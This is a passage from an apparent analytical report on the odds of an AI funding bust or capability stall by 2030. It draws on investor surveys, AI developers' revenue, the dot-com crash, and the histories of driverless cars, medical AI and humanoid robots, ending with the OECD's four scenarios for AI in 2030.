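Bank of America's November survey of fund managers is better evidence that opinion had changed. The share who said companies were investing too much exceeded the share who said too little by 38 percentage points, which Stringham notes was a record. The 169 participants, who manage $461 billion, were surveyed from November 6 to 12, according to 东方财富网's *美银全球基金经理调查：科技股净超配比例现2006年以来最大降幅* (2026). The Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ reported in *Bank of America* (2026) that 34% named an AI bubble as the greatest risk to the world economy, up from 23% a month earlier.

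*Fund Managers Cut Their Tech Overweight by the Most Since 2006* (2026) adds that 52% of managers expected at least one of the largest AI infrastructure companies to announce a spending cut within six months. Only 16% wanted companies to raise capital spending. The share of managers holding more technology stock than their benchmark exceeded the share holding less by 12 percentage points, down from 37 in October. But the managers kept very little cash and hardly any expected a recession, so they were reducing their technology holdings rather than preparing for a collapse.

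A spending cut at one company would fall far short of an AI winter. If Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta all cut their spending by a third, they would still be spending nearly twice as much as in 2024. Even if they halved it, which is the threshold Erich Grunewald chose in 2023 for an AI winter, their spending would remain well above the 2024 level.

Investors also acted more hopefully that month than their survey answers suggested. On November 18, the day after the survey's results appeared, Anthropic priced its shares at $83, above its own range of $70 to $78, and sold more than it had first planned. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation*, calls the $81 billion sale the largest initial public offering (a company's first sale of shares to the public) in history. Anthropic itself sold about $79 billion of the shares. Leading companies could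 still raise money, but it was harder for others. Several other technology companies had recently withdrawn their offerings, and borrowing had become more expensive.

### The case that revenue will fall short

Gary Marcus, who now relies more on financial arguments than technical ones, published an essay in November called *The great Generative AI unraveling*. Ed Zitron, who writes a newsletter about the technology industry, had set out detailed figures in June. His main claim is that AI needs at least $3 trillion of revenue by the end of 2030 to pay for what companies are building.

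Zitron estimates that the 190 gigawatts of planned data centers would cost $9.5 trillion to $15 trillion, at $80 billion to $100 billion per gigawatt. Multiplying those figures gives $15 trillion to $19 trillion. The larger problem is the 190 gigawatts, which is several times what all AI chips draw today. Developers announce many more sites than they build, and only the sites they build need revenue. Zitron's argument about credit is stronger. By his estimate, lenders provide barely $250 billion a year for data centers, and the plans would require two to four times as much.

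The $3 trillion target is high but not absurd, if it means the total over several years. OpenAI and Anthropic together took in $27 billion in the third quarter, or $108 billion a year at that pace. To collect $3 trillion from 2027 through 2030, they would have to increase their revenue about 2.2-fold each year, well below their current growth rate. But by the end of 2030 they would be taking in about $2.5 trillion a year, more than the world now spends on software. Google, Microsoft and others would earn part of the $3 trillion, which makes the target somewhat easier to reach.

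In June, Zitron counted $375 billion of commitments by Anthropic and argued that the company had to reach its projected revenue of $174 billion a year by 2029 to pay for them. The commitments have since grown 2.4-fold. If the revenue needed grew in proportion, it would be about $415 billion a year, six times the current pace. This estimate is crude because the newer contracts may run longer. Anthropic would reach that revenue in five quarters if it kept growing by 47% a quarter, but it could fall short if growth kept slowing as it did between the second quarter and the third.

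The usual reply is that revenue is growing faster than almost anyone predicted. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calls revenue the AI measure that is hardest to game, since companies rarely pay more and more for something useless. The combined revenue of the leading developers, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. Early in 2026 it was growing eightfold a year. Todd asked whether Anthropic's growth would slow to OpenAI's rate once it had caught up. Their growth rates did converge in the third quarter, but OpenAI's had also risen. Together they grew about 4.7-fold a year, the same rate as in 2025.

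*AI investment boom puts Big Tech's free cash flow under pressure* (Murugaboopathy and Dogra, 2026) found that by July the big cloud companies were also seeing early returns on their AI investment, though their free cash flow was shrinking. Revenue growth is strong evidence that people want AI, but weaker evidence that AI can pay for itself, because a company can attract plenty of buyers by selling a dollar's worth of compute for fifty cents. This objection applies much more to OpenAI than to Anthropic.

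### What companies get for their spending

Customers will keep paying for AI only if it is worth the price to them. As evidence that it isn't, pessimists often cite *The GenAI Divide*, a report from MIT's NANDA project, which stated in the summer of 2025 that 95% of organizations were getting no return from generative AI. The researchers reviewed about 300 publicly announced AI projects, interviewed people at 52 organizations, and surveyed 153 senior leaders at conferences.

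The 95% figure covers only AI tools built for a specific task, and it counts organizations that never tried one. Of the organizations in the study, 60% had looked into such tools, 20% had run a pilot and 5% had put a tool into regular use with a measurable effect, so 25% of those that ran a pilot succeeded. For general chatbots such as ChatGPT, 50% had run a pilot and 40% had gone on to use them, a success rate of 80%. The sample was small and not random, and the researchers relied largely on what people told them. They also looked for returns within about six months, which is early for tools that require a company to reorganize. NANDA develops infrastructure for AI agents, and the report recommended systems of that general type.

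Larger surveys disagree, largely because they ask different people. The accounting firm PwC surveyed 4,454 chief executives for a report in January 2026, and 56% had seen neither higher revenue nor lower costs from AI. The Wharton School surveyed about 800 senior managers at large American companies in 2025, and roughly three-quarters reported a positive return. Many of those managers were responsible for the spending, which gave them a reason to see it as a success. The chief executives see the whole company's accounts, where a gain in one department can easily be too small to notice.

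Studies that measure work directly suggest that both groups may be right. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed about 5,000 customer-support agents at one software company as it introduced an AI assistant in stages. Agents with the assistant solved 15% more problems per hour, and new agents gained the most. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records of pay and hours. Chatbot users saved about 3% of their working time on average, but the chatbots had almost no effect on earnings or hours in the first two years after ChatGPT appeared.

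Both studies used models that are now far out of date, and neither included agents that can work for hours. But they still help explain why AI companies' revenue can grow while nine in ten executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues had seen no effect on productivity or employment.

If an employee costs $100,000 a year, saving 3% of their time is worth $3,000, many times the price of a chatbot subscription. That saving improves the company's finances only if the company finds a use for the extra hours.

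### What a crash would do

Suppose investors lost confidence in mid-2027. Companies that spend more than they earn would run into trouble first, because they would have to pay more for loans and sell shares at low prices, if they could sell them at all. They would cancel orders that are not yet binding and try to renegotiate leases. Chipmakers would see orders fall within months. Growth in the world's compute would slow later, since builders would finish many of the sites already under construction, so the largest effect on AI progress would probably come in 2028 and 2029.

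Developers would then have to choose between serving customers and doing research, and research is easier to cut because customers bring in money immediately. To break even on its third-quarter revenue, OpenAI would have to cut its costs by more than half. If serving customers still takes about half of its compute, it would have little left for experiments and large training runs unless it raised its prices. A funding crash could therefore slow the growth of AI's abilities much more than the growth of total compute.

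The existing chips would keep running. Renting an H100 costs around $2 an hour by Todd's figure, while powering and cooling it costs perhaps 11 cents (1.4 kilowatts at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour). If the owner went bankrupt, whoever bought the chips cheaply could rent them out for far less than $2 and still make money. AI would become cheaper to use, and more firms might buy it even as the companies that built the data centers failed.

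How much compute a developer could still gain depends on its budget. Todd notes that the price of compute has historically fallen by about 30% a year, despite a recent rise. At that rate, the same money buys about 1.43 times (1/0.7) as much compute each year as the year before. The table compares three cases, each starting at 1: a developer that rents all its compute on a flat budget, one that has to halve its budget, and fourfold yearly growth like OpenAI's in 2024 and 2025.

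| Years after the crash | Flat budget | Budget halved, then flat | Fourfold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 4 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 16 |
| 3 | 2.9 | 1.5 | 64 |

On a flat budget, compute would nearly triple in three years instead of growing 64-fold. This would be a severe slowdown, but not a stall according to the model of Whitfill and colleagues. If the budget were halved, the developer would need two years to get back to its original level of compute. During that time, all progress would have to come from better methods, and the developer could run fewer experiments to find them. If every leading developer were in the same position, a stall would become a real possibility.

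The leading developers are unlikely to all lose their funding at once, because they do not all depend on the same investors. Microsoft made a profit of nearly $134 billion in its latest financial year, and Alphabet and Meta could return to positive cash flow by building less. A glut of chips would push the price of renting them down faster than 30% a year, which would help any developer that still had money.

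### The dot-com crash

The internet industry went through a crash of this kind. The Nasdaq index fell by 78% between March 2000 and October 2002, and hundreds of internet companies closed. Over the same years people went online faster than ever, and the number of internet users worldwide grew from roughly 400 million in 2000 to about a billion in 2005.

Circular deals made the crash worse. Lucent, which made telephone and network equipment, had lent heavily to the young telecom companies that bought its products. One of them, Winstar, went bankrupt in April 2001 after Lucent refused to lend it more, and Lucent lost much of the money it had lent. Telecom companies had also laid far more optical fiber than anyone needed. The surplus made bandwidth cheap, which later helped businesses such as online video.

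Which companies survived depended on when they raised money. Amazon borrowed €690 million in February 2000, a month before the market peaked, and survived a fall of more than 90% in its share price. Anthropic's sale of shares in November 2026 may prove equally well timed.

The comparison supports the view that people would keep using AI after a crash, but gives less support to the view that AI would keep improving at its present rate. Fiber in the ground stays useful for decades, whereas AI chips lose most of their value within several years, so a surplus of chips from 2027 would be much less useful in 2032. The internet also became more useful as more people joined it, and no single project had to be larger than the last. Frontier models have so far improved partly by using ever more compute, and somebody has to pay for each increase before knowing the results.

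## What happened in driverless cars, medicine and robotics

Carmakers and investors took the same risk in the 2010s when they spent billions on driverless cars that nobody had yet shown to work. The driverless car sector went through a winter just as language models were taking off, and has since partly recovered. Medical AI had a milder winter, and humanoid robots are still booming.

### The driverless promises and the closures that followed

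Google started a self-driving project in 2009, and by 2016 much of the car industry was promising driverless cars by about 2020. In August 2016, Ford said it would have a car without a steering wheel or pedals in commercial service by 2021. General Motors (GM), which had just bought the startup Cruise, later set a 2019 target for robotaxis in large cities. Waymo, the Alphabet company that grew out of Google's project, agreed in March 2018 to take up to 20,000 Jaguars, enough for a million trips a day. In August 2018, Morgan Stanley analysts estimated that Waymo was worth $175 billion.

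On the night of March 18, 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. American accident investigators found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle. Each time it changed the label, it discarded her earlier path, so it could not predict where she was going. Uber had not designed the software to expect pedestrians away from crosswalks, and had added a one-second delay before emergency braking to avoid stopping for false alarms. The safety driver was watching a show on her phone.

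Uber continued for more than two years before handing its self-driving unit to the startup Aurora in December 2020, in a deal that included a $400 million investment by Uber in Aurora. Morgan Stanley had already cut its estimate of Waymo's value to $105 billion, and Waymo's first outside investors reportedly valued it at about $30 billion in 2020. Analysts' estimates and investors' valuations are not strictly comparable, but the fall is too large for that alone to explain.

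Expectations for driverless cars peaked in 2018. Funding peaked again in 2021, when low interest rates lifted the whole technology industry and investors valued Cruise at more than $30 billion. The worst period came soon afterward. In October 2022, five weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint company, Argo AI, and Ford wrote off $2.7 billion. Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, said the industry had spent about $100 billion and no one had found a profitable business model at scale.

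Cruise failed after a single accident. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Regulators found that Cruise had not been open with them about the dragging, and California suspended its permits three weeks after the accident. GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion.

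These closures were an unusually clear case of a sector winter. The main cause was that a car has to handle many rare situations without help. Each company needed years of expensive driving to find these situations and get its cars to handle them, and most of the parent companies stopped funding the work before it was finished. Even Waymo laid off about 200 people in early 2023 and gave up its trucking program that summer.

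### Waymo's growth and its limits

Waymo opened a fully driverless service in the suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020 and expanded slowly. Alphabet could afford to keep funding it, and Waymo kept its cars to areas it had mapped in detail. Waymo's weekly paid rides are the easiest way to date the recovery. The first two figures below come from eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, the third from Hong (2026), *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*, and the last from Nusca (2026), *What California regulators want from Waymo*.

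| Date | Rides per week | Doubling time since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 10,000 | – |
| April 2025 | 250,000 | 5 months |
| February 2026 | more than 400,000 | about 15 months |
| November 2026 | more than 500,000 | about 28 months |

The last doubling time is rough because both figures used to calculate it are minimums, but growth has clearly slowed. eWeek expected Waymo to reach a million rides a week by early 2026 if the earlier pace continued, and Waymo reached less than half that.

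Part of the slowdown came from Waymo's decision to stop using freeways for more than two months in the spring and summer of 2026, after its cars had driven into construction zones. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) analyzes the figures that Waymo reports to a California regulator. Rides in the state averaged about 288,000 a week in July and August, 9% below June, then rose to a record 357,000 in September as freeway access returned. September's total was 50% higher than a year earlier.

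Funding has also returned. In February Waymo raised $16 billion at a valuation of $126 billion. It said the money would help it enter more than 20 additional cities during 2026. In October it borrowed $5 billion, its first loan. Waymo was operating in six American metropolitan areas in February and, according to Hong, in 15 American cities by the end of October. It has also announced plans for London, Munich and Singapore.

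Waymo still loses a lot of money. Other Bets, the Alphabet division that includes Waymo and several smaller businesses, lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $372 million. If Waymo accounted for the whole loss and gave half a million rides a week, it lost about $315 per ride. Much of this must be the cost of preparing new cities, so the figure does not show what a ride costs in an established one.

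Hubbard's figures on ordinary operations are more worrying for the business. In the third quarter, 47.9% of Waymo's miles in California had no rider aboard, up from 41.1% in the second. Human taxi drivers also drive empty between fares. Waymo's remote staff helped the cars 161,824 times, or about once every 206 miles. Waymo has to cut the cost of both empty miles and remote help to earn back what Alphabet has spent since 2009.

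Other companies besides Waymo have recovered. The Chinese company Baidu reported 250,000 fully driverless rides a week in October 2025, and Amazon's Zoox began carrying passengers in Las Vegas that autumn. The sector's slump therefore lasted from late 2022 to about the end of 2023, and the recovery was well under way when GM gave up.

General AI models did little to get Waymo's driverless service started. Its cars depend on laser sensors, detailed maps, remote staff and millions of miles of its own driving data, all of which Waymo put in place for this one use. It did borrow methods from the rest of AI, including the type of neural network behind language models. In February 2026 it described a simulator, built on a general model from Google DeepMind, that generates rare scenes such as a tornado for its software to practice on. By then Waymo was already giving 400,000 rides a week. Tesla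 is trying a more general approach, with cameras and a single network that learns to drive from examples. When it began offering rides in Austin in June 2025, each car had an employee in the passenger seat.

### How many miles it takes to prove that a car is safe

Even a very good driverless car needs a long record before anyone can show that it is safe. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, worked out how long for the RAND Corporation. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If a car has a probability *F* of causing a death in any one mile, its chance of driving *n* miles without one is (1 − *F*)^*n*. To be 95% confident that it is no worse than a human driver, a developer needs a distance that a car with the human death rate would have only a 5% chance of completing without a death:

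(1 − *F*)^*n* = 0.05, so *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *F*)

To show with 95% confidence that their fatality rate is below 1.09 per 100 million miles, driverless cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would need about 12 and a half years to cover that distance.

That is the easiest version of the test. Kalra and Paddock calculated that measuring a death rate of that size to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles. Showing that a car's death rate is 20% lower than that of human drivers would take about 11 billion miles, or 500 years for the same fleet. They concluded that developers could not prove the cars safe by test driving before selling them.

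Waymo has passed the 275-million-mile mark. Alphabet's chief executive said in October that it had exceeded 300 million miles, according to 观点新媒体's *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里* (2026). However, the 275-million-mile calculation requires that nobody died, and Waymo cars have been involved in at least three fatal crashes. In San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles, one of them an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another. In Tempe that September, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo and a second car then struck him. In Dallas in August 2026, a car hit a man and threw him against a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026).

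None of these accounts suggests that Waymo's software caused the death, but the human death rate also includes people who died through somebody else's fault. With three deaths, the same statistical test requires about 710 million miles. Waymo drove about 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026, so at that pace it would reach that total near the end of 2028, if nobody else died. This comparison is somewhat unfair to Waymo because RAND's rate counts each death once, however many vehicles were in the crash, and covers the whole country instead of the streets Waymo uses.

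Researchers got around the problem by counting injuries, which are reported about 70 times as often as deaths. Kalra and Paddock had calculated that 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a driverless car was no worse than human drivers on this measure. In 2024 Waymo's own researchers published a comparison based on 7.1 million miles. By 2025 they had data from 56.7 million miles, enough to examine serious injuries and 11 types of crash, and they found 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than human drivers would have had.

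Insurance claims are more frequent still, and they do not depend on police reports, which miss many small accidents. In a 2024 study with Waymo covering 25.3 million miles, the insurer Swiss Re found two injury claims where it would have expected 26 from human drivers.

The latest figures from Waymo cover 271.3 million miles in five metropolitan areas up to June 2026:

| Kind of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers in the same areas | Difference |
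|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Waymo had about three crashes with a serious injury or death where human drivers would have had about 58. Chance could not plausibly explain a gap that large. The method is a somewhat bigger source of doubt. Because people do not report every accident, Waymo assumes that police records miss 32% of injury crashes and raises the human figure accordingly. Without that correction, Waymo would have 74% fewer injury crashes than human drivers instead of 82% fewer, which is still a large difference.

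The main weakness of the data is that the human benchmark excludes freeways and none of these cities gets much snow. Quartz (2026) reports a similar objection from analysts, who say the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. A low rate of ordinary injuries also doesn't prove a low rate of deaths, since a machine might make few common mistakes but an occasional fatal one.

Regulators have also found failures that hardly affect these averages. On November 6, 2026, the federal road safety agency opened an inquiry into whether a software update had stopped Waymos from passing school buses that had their stop signs out. Most of the reported incidents happened after the date by which Waymo said it had installed the fix everywhere, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Waymo reported no collisions in its filing. In June, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis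 because they might drive into construction zones (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*).

On November 11 California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard". Several had entered a closed construction area, and another had tried to get around police cars that were slowing traffic. Waymo then paused freeway rides in every city. Nusca reports that the ban will last until Waymo shows that its cars respond safely to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

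A company can therefore have an excellent average safety record and still lose access to part of its market. Current injury statistics indicate that people are safer with Waymo on city streets, but they can't predict whether a car will behave correctly at the next unusual roadblock, and a regulator has to consider both.

### Watson Health and the first wave of medical AI

IBM's Watson beat two champions at the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in February 2011, and IBM soon began selling it as a medical adviser. In 2015 IBM created its Watson Health division, and over the next year or so it spent about $4 billion on companies that held medical images and patient records.

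Its best-known product, Watson for Oncology, suggested treatments for cancer. Doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York trained it largely on hypothetical patients, so its suggestions reflected one hospital's preferences rather than real patients' outcomes. A Danish hospital found that it agreed with local doctors in only about a third of cases and decided not to buy it. In 2018 the health news site STAT published extracts from internal IBM documents that described unsafe and incorrect recommendations.

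MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston had meanwhile spent $62 million on a separate Watson project and shelved it without using it on patients. One reason was that the hospital switched to an electronic records system that Watson could not read. IBM sold most of Watson Health to an investment firm in 2022, reportedly for a little over $1 billion.

Watson had some of the same problems as the medical expert systems of the 1980s, including a poor fit with doctors' work. But IBM also promised far more than the technology could do. Watson's quiz program found short answers in a large body of text, whereas choosing a cancer treatment means weighing incomplete records and trials with conflicting results.

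Expectations for medical AI peaked around 2016 and were lowest in 2022 and 2023. Britain's Babylon Health, which offered diagnosis by chatbot, and America's Olive AI, which automated hospital paperwork, were each worth about $4 billion in 2021 and collapsed in 2023. Funding for all digital health startups in the United States fell from about $29 billion in 2021 to about $10 billion in 2024, then recovered to about $14 billion in 2025, according to the research firm Rock Health. Higher interest rates explain part of the fall, so it overstates how far investors had turned against medical AI.

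### Radiologists after Hinton's forecast

In November 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks later won him a Nobel Prize, said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that AI would read scans better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten.

The ten years have passed, and hospitals want more radiologists than before. Deena Mousa's essay *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025) reports that American training programs offered a record 1,208 places in 2025 and that vacancy rates were at an all-time high. Radiologists earned an average of $520,000, 48% more than in 2015. Hinton said in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the reading of images. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

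His forecast went wrong partly because radiologists spend most of their time on work other than reading images. Mousa cites a study in which they spent 36% of their time reading images and the rest on patients, colleagues, supervision and other work. If AI read every image perfectly and instantly, a radiologist could handle only about 56% more cases (1/0.64 ≈ 1.56). Demand for scans has also kept growing, and regulators and insurers still generally expect a doctor to sign the report.

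The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized six AI-enabled medical devices in 2015 and 223 in 2023. By July 2025 its list had about 1,250 devices, roughly three-quarters of them for radiology. Most of the radiology devices look for one kind of abnormality, such as a bleed in the brain or a nodule in the lung, while a radiologist has to notice hundreds.

Medical AI products can be authorized without being widely used. Kevin Wu and colleagues searched American insurance claims from 2018 to mid-2023 for medical AI that doctors could bill for. They found about 67,000 claims for software that assesses heart disease from scans, about 15,000 for software that detects diabetic eye disease, and very few for nearly everything else. Hospitals also use AI that they cannot bill for separately, so total use was higher, but still far lower than one would expect from the number of authorized products.

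### Accuracy in studies and use in clinics

A system that is accurate in a study can work less well in a clinic for ordinary reasons. Google's software for detecting diabetic eye disease was about as accurate as specialists on stored images. When Emma Beede and colleagues at Google studied it in 11 clinics in Thailand, it rejected 21% of the 1,838 images nurses submitted, often because the room was too bright for a good photograph. Patients whose images were rejected had to travel to see a specialist, even when the nurse could see nothing wrong.

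Chatbots have had a different problem, which is that people using them do not always do as well as the model alone. In a 2024 experiment, Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors difficult written cases. Doctors who could use GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those who could not, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford found a wider gap among 1,298 members of the public. The models named a relevant condition in 95% of cases when given the full description, but people who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 35%. Users left out important details and sometimes ignored good suggestions.

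Both experiments used models that are now well behind the best available. Newer models may be better at asking for missing details, which would narrow the gap even if their medical knowledge were no better.

Breast cancer screening has the strongest evidence of benefit in practice. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. The software gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read the low-risk images, and two read the high-risk ones. Screening with AI found 29% more cancers and cut the number of readings by 44%.

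Some cancers found by screening would never have caused harm, so the number found is not the best test. A better one is the number that appear between one screening and the next, which are the cancers that screening missed. The final results, published in The Lancet in January 2026, showed 1.55 such cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The trial was designed to show that AI was no worse, and it did. It began in 2021, so the results took almost five years and apply to software older than ChatGPT.

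General models have been tested in clinics too. In 2025 OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, studied 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. A system based on GPT-4o read the clinician's notes during the visit and warned of possible mistakes. Clinicians who had it made 16% fewer errors in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment, as judged by doctors who reviewed the records. Patients did not report significantly better recoveries. OpenAI had an interest in the result, but the study was large and took place in ordinary clinics.

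The biggest commercial success is a much less ambitious product, the "ambient scribe", which listens to a consultation and writes the notes. The investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated that American health providers spent $600 million on scribes in 2025. The Permanente Medical Group in California used them in about 2.6 million visits over 63 weeks and estimated that they saved 15,800 hours, or only about 22 seconds per visit. Doctors mostly like them anyway, because scribes let them look at the patient instead of the keyboard.

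Medical AI therefore recovered for two reasons. Specialized image software kept improving through the downturn, at a pace that depended on trials and approvals no general model could speed up. After 2023, general models attracted the new investment, mainly for notes and advice, where a doctor checks the result. Neither kind of AI has come close to replacing doctors, the outcome investors expected in 2016.

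### Humanoid robots and their funding

Companies also retreated from robotics before the present boom. Rethink Robotics, maker of the two-armed factory robot Baxter, closed in 2018. OpenAI had disbanded its robotics team by 2021 because it could not get enough data, and Alphabet closed its Everyday Robots project in early 2023. Ordinary industrial robots sold well throughout. Factories installed 542,000 in 2024, most of which repeat fixed movements in a space arranged for them.

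Investors changed their minds because language models offered a possible way for robots to cope with places that hadn't been set up for them. In July 2023 Google DeepMind presented RT-2, an early vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movement. Its developers started with a model trained on text and images from the web. They divided each part of an arm's movement, such as how far to move left or turn the wrist, into 256 steps and wrote the steps as numbers. The model could then learn to produce a movement the same way it produced a sentence. RT-2 succeeded 62% of the time on objects and instructions absent from its robot training, compared with 32% for its predecessor.

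Later models produce smoother movements and work in more places. In 2025 the startup Physical Intelligence showed a robot tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had not trained in. That November the company trained a newer model through practice, with people correcting its mistakes. A robot running that model made espresso drinks for 13 hours, and output per hour on the hardest tasks more than doubled.

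These are selected tasks, and robots do much worse in wider tests. The 12% success rate on household tasks that Stanford reported in the spring of 2026 is far too low for a product. When 1X began taking orders for its $20,000 home robot, NEO, in October 2025, it planned to have employees operate the robot remotely for chores it could not do alone.

Factory work is further along. The startup Figure reported in November 2025 that its humanoid robots had worked at a BMW plant in South Carolina for more than 1,250 hours over 11 months and loaded more than 90,000 metal parts, or about one every 50 seconds. The robots repeated a single task that a conventional robot arm might also do. Elon Musk had expected thousands of Tesla's Optimus robots to be doing useful work by the end of 2025, but he conceded in January 2026 that they were not yet doing a significant amount.

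Funding has grown much faster than these abilities. Figure's valuation rose from $2.6 billion in February 2024 to $39 billion in September 2025. Skild AI, which makes software for many kinds of robot, raised $1.4 billion in January 2026 at a valuation of more than $14 billion. Crunchbase, which tracks startups, counted nearly $14 billion in funding for robotics companies in 2025, up from about $8 billion in 2024 and slightly above the previous peak in 2021.

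Sales are tiny in comparison. The research firm Omdia estimated that companies shipped about 13,000 humanoids in 2025, most of them Chinese. At an assumed average price of $30,000, that is about $400 million, or 1% of Figure's valuation alone. Many of the robots went to laboratories, schools and shows. China's economic planning agency warned of a bubble in November 2025, when the country had more than 150 humanoid makers.

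Whether robots' abilities can catch up depends largely on data. Developers of language models could use text that was already on the web, but somebody has to produce each hour of robot experience. Physical Intelligence trained its first model on about 10,000 hours. A year later, the startup Generalist AI reported 270,000 hours and said that its models improved predictably as it added more. If that pattern continues, companies can make robots more capable by paying for more data, and their high valuations are more justified than they look.

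Rodney Brooks, who co-founded iRobot and Rethink, disagrees. In his 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he argues that people handle objects mainly by touch, using about 17,000 sensors in each hand, and that videos of people working contain none of this information. He also warns that a full-sized walking robot is dangerous to people nearby when it falls. Brooks's companies competed with some of the robots he criticizes, but his point about touch is sound. It applies most to handling cables, cloth and tools, and much less to lifting boxes.

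The current boom in humanoid robots began in 2023 and has not yet slumped. General AI models started it, but further progress depends on hands, batteries, safety certification and robot data, which better chatbots do not provide. Humanoids in 2026 look much like driverless cars in 2018, with impressive demonstrations, few paying customers and valuations based on success within a few years. Driverless cars took about another seven years to reach several hundred thousand rides a week. If humanoids take as long, many of their investors will have to wait until after 2030, and a winter in the sector before then is more likely than not.

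## What forecasters and official scenarios expect by 2030

Governments have to plan for 2030 without knowing what AI will be able to do by then. The OECD and the British government have both published scenarios to help with this. Several research groups have also asked experts and practiced forecasters for dates and probabilities.

### The OECD's four scenarios

The OECD's scenarios come from *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a February 2026 working paper by Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues that does not represent the OECD's official views. The team reviewed the research, interviewed nine specialists in computer science and robotics, and had an OECD expert group comment on the results. They used only information available up to October 2025.

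They rate nine abilities, from language and creativity to robotic intelligence, on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 is roughly human level. At the end of 2024 the best systems scored 2 or 3 on all nine. To make the scenarios concrete, they also extended measured time horizons to mid-2030, with a different assumption for each scenario:

| Scenario | Assumption about the time horizon | Software tasks, 50% success | Tasks on real websites, 50% success | Historical comparison |
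|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Stops at twice its 2025 length | 4 hours | 4 minutes | Speed of airliners |
| Progress slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer | 2 days | 1 hour | Discovery of antibiotics |
| Progress continues | Doubles at the same rate as before | 24 days | 14 days | Moore's law |
| Progress accelerates | Each doubling comes 10% faster | more than a month | more than a month | Cost of DNA sequencing |

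If progress stalls, the best AI of 2030 will closely resemble that of 2025. It will do short, well-defined tasks, sometimes make things up, and need detailed instructions and checking, although companies will keep building better products with it. This could happen if nobody found a new method as important as the transformer (the 2017 network design behind today's language models) and either larger models and more training in reasoning stopped helping or investment collapsed. Airliner speeds similarly rose quickly from 1930 to 1960, then leveled off at about 500 knots because drag increases sharply near the speed of sound. Air travel kept growing for decades afterward, so a stall in AI's abilities would not necessarily cause a winter.

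In a scenario where progress slows, AI in 2030 can reason about mathematics and science like a researcher and do computer work that takes a person hours or days. People still have to define its tasks and review important decisions, and robots mostly stay in laboratories and warehouses. Progress slows because researchers have already found the easy improvements and investors spend less as they get less for their money. Antibiotic discovery slowed in this way after the 1960s, when existing methods had found most of what they could.

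In the scenario where progress continues, AI completes month-long professional projects on a computer from general directions. Better versions of today's workarounds partly make up for its inability to learn on the job, and robots perform some complex tasks outside factories. Progress at this rate requires compute to keep growing or new methods to keep arriving as often as before. Under Moore's law, the power of computer chips doubled about every two years for five decades, though chipmakers needed more and more researchers to sustain that rate.

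If progress accelerates, AI matches or beats people at nearly all mental work, keeps learning, and revises its own plans, but robots still lag behind people in most jobs. Larger models, breakthroughs and AI's own work on research all contribute to this. The acceleration would resemble that of DNA sequencing, whose cost fell faster than exponentially between 2000 and 2020 as new methods replaced old ones.

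Hobbs and colleagues gave no probabilities because nobody knows how long the recent sources of progress will last. The experts they interviewed mostly expected progress to fall between "slows" and "continues", but they had little confidence in their predictions, and some thought a stall was plausible. Leaving out probabilities is honest, but it gives little help to a government deciding how much to spend on preparing for each scenario. Listing four scenarios can also make them look equally likely, which the paper doesn't claim.

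### Variants in which only some abilities stop

The four main scenarios assume that different AI abilities keep improving at their present relative rates. Hobbs and colleagues drop this assumption in eight variants, some of which come close to the technical side of a winter in a single sector.

In "Digital-Only AI", a variant of "progress continues", AI reaches level 4 in problem solving, creativity and memory, but physical manipulation and robotic intelligence stay at level 2. AI could run a month-long software project but could not reliably tidy a kitchen. In "Forgetful AI", better notes and longer inputs do not make up for the lack of continual learning. Such systems do well on self-contained tasks but fail when they must retain new knowledge, which would limit office agents much more than AI used for mathematics. In "AI as a Narrow Tool", a variant of the stall scenario, AI improves in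 areas like coding and theorem proving but hardly anywhere else.

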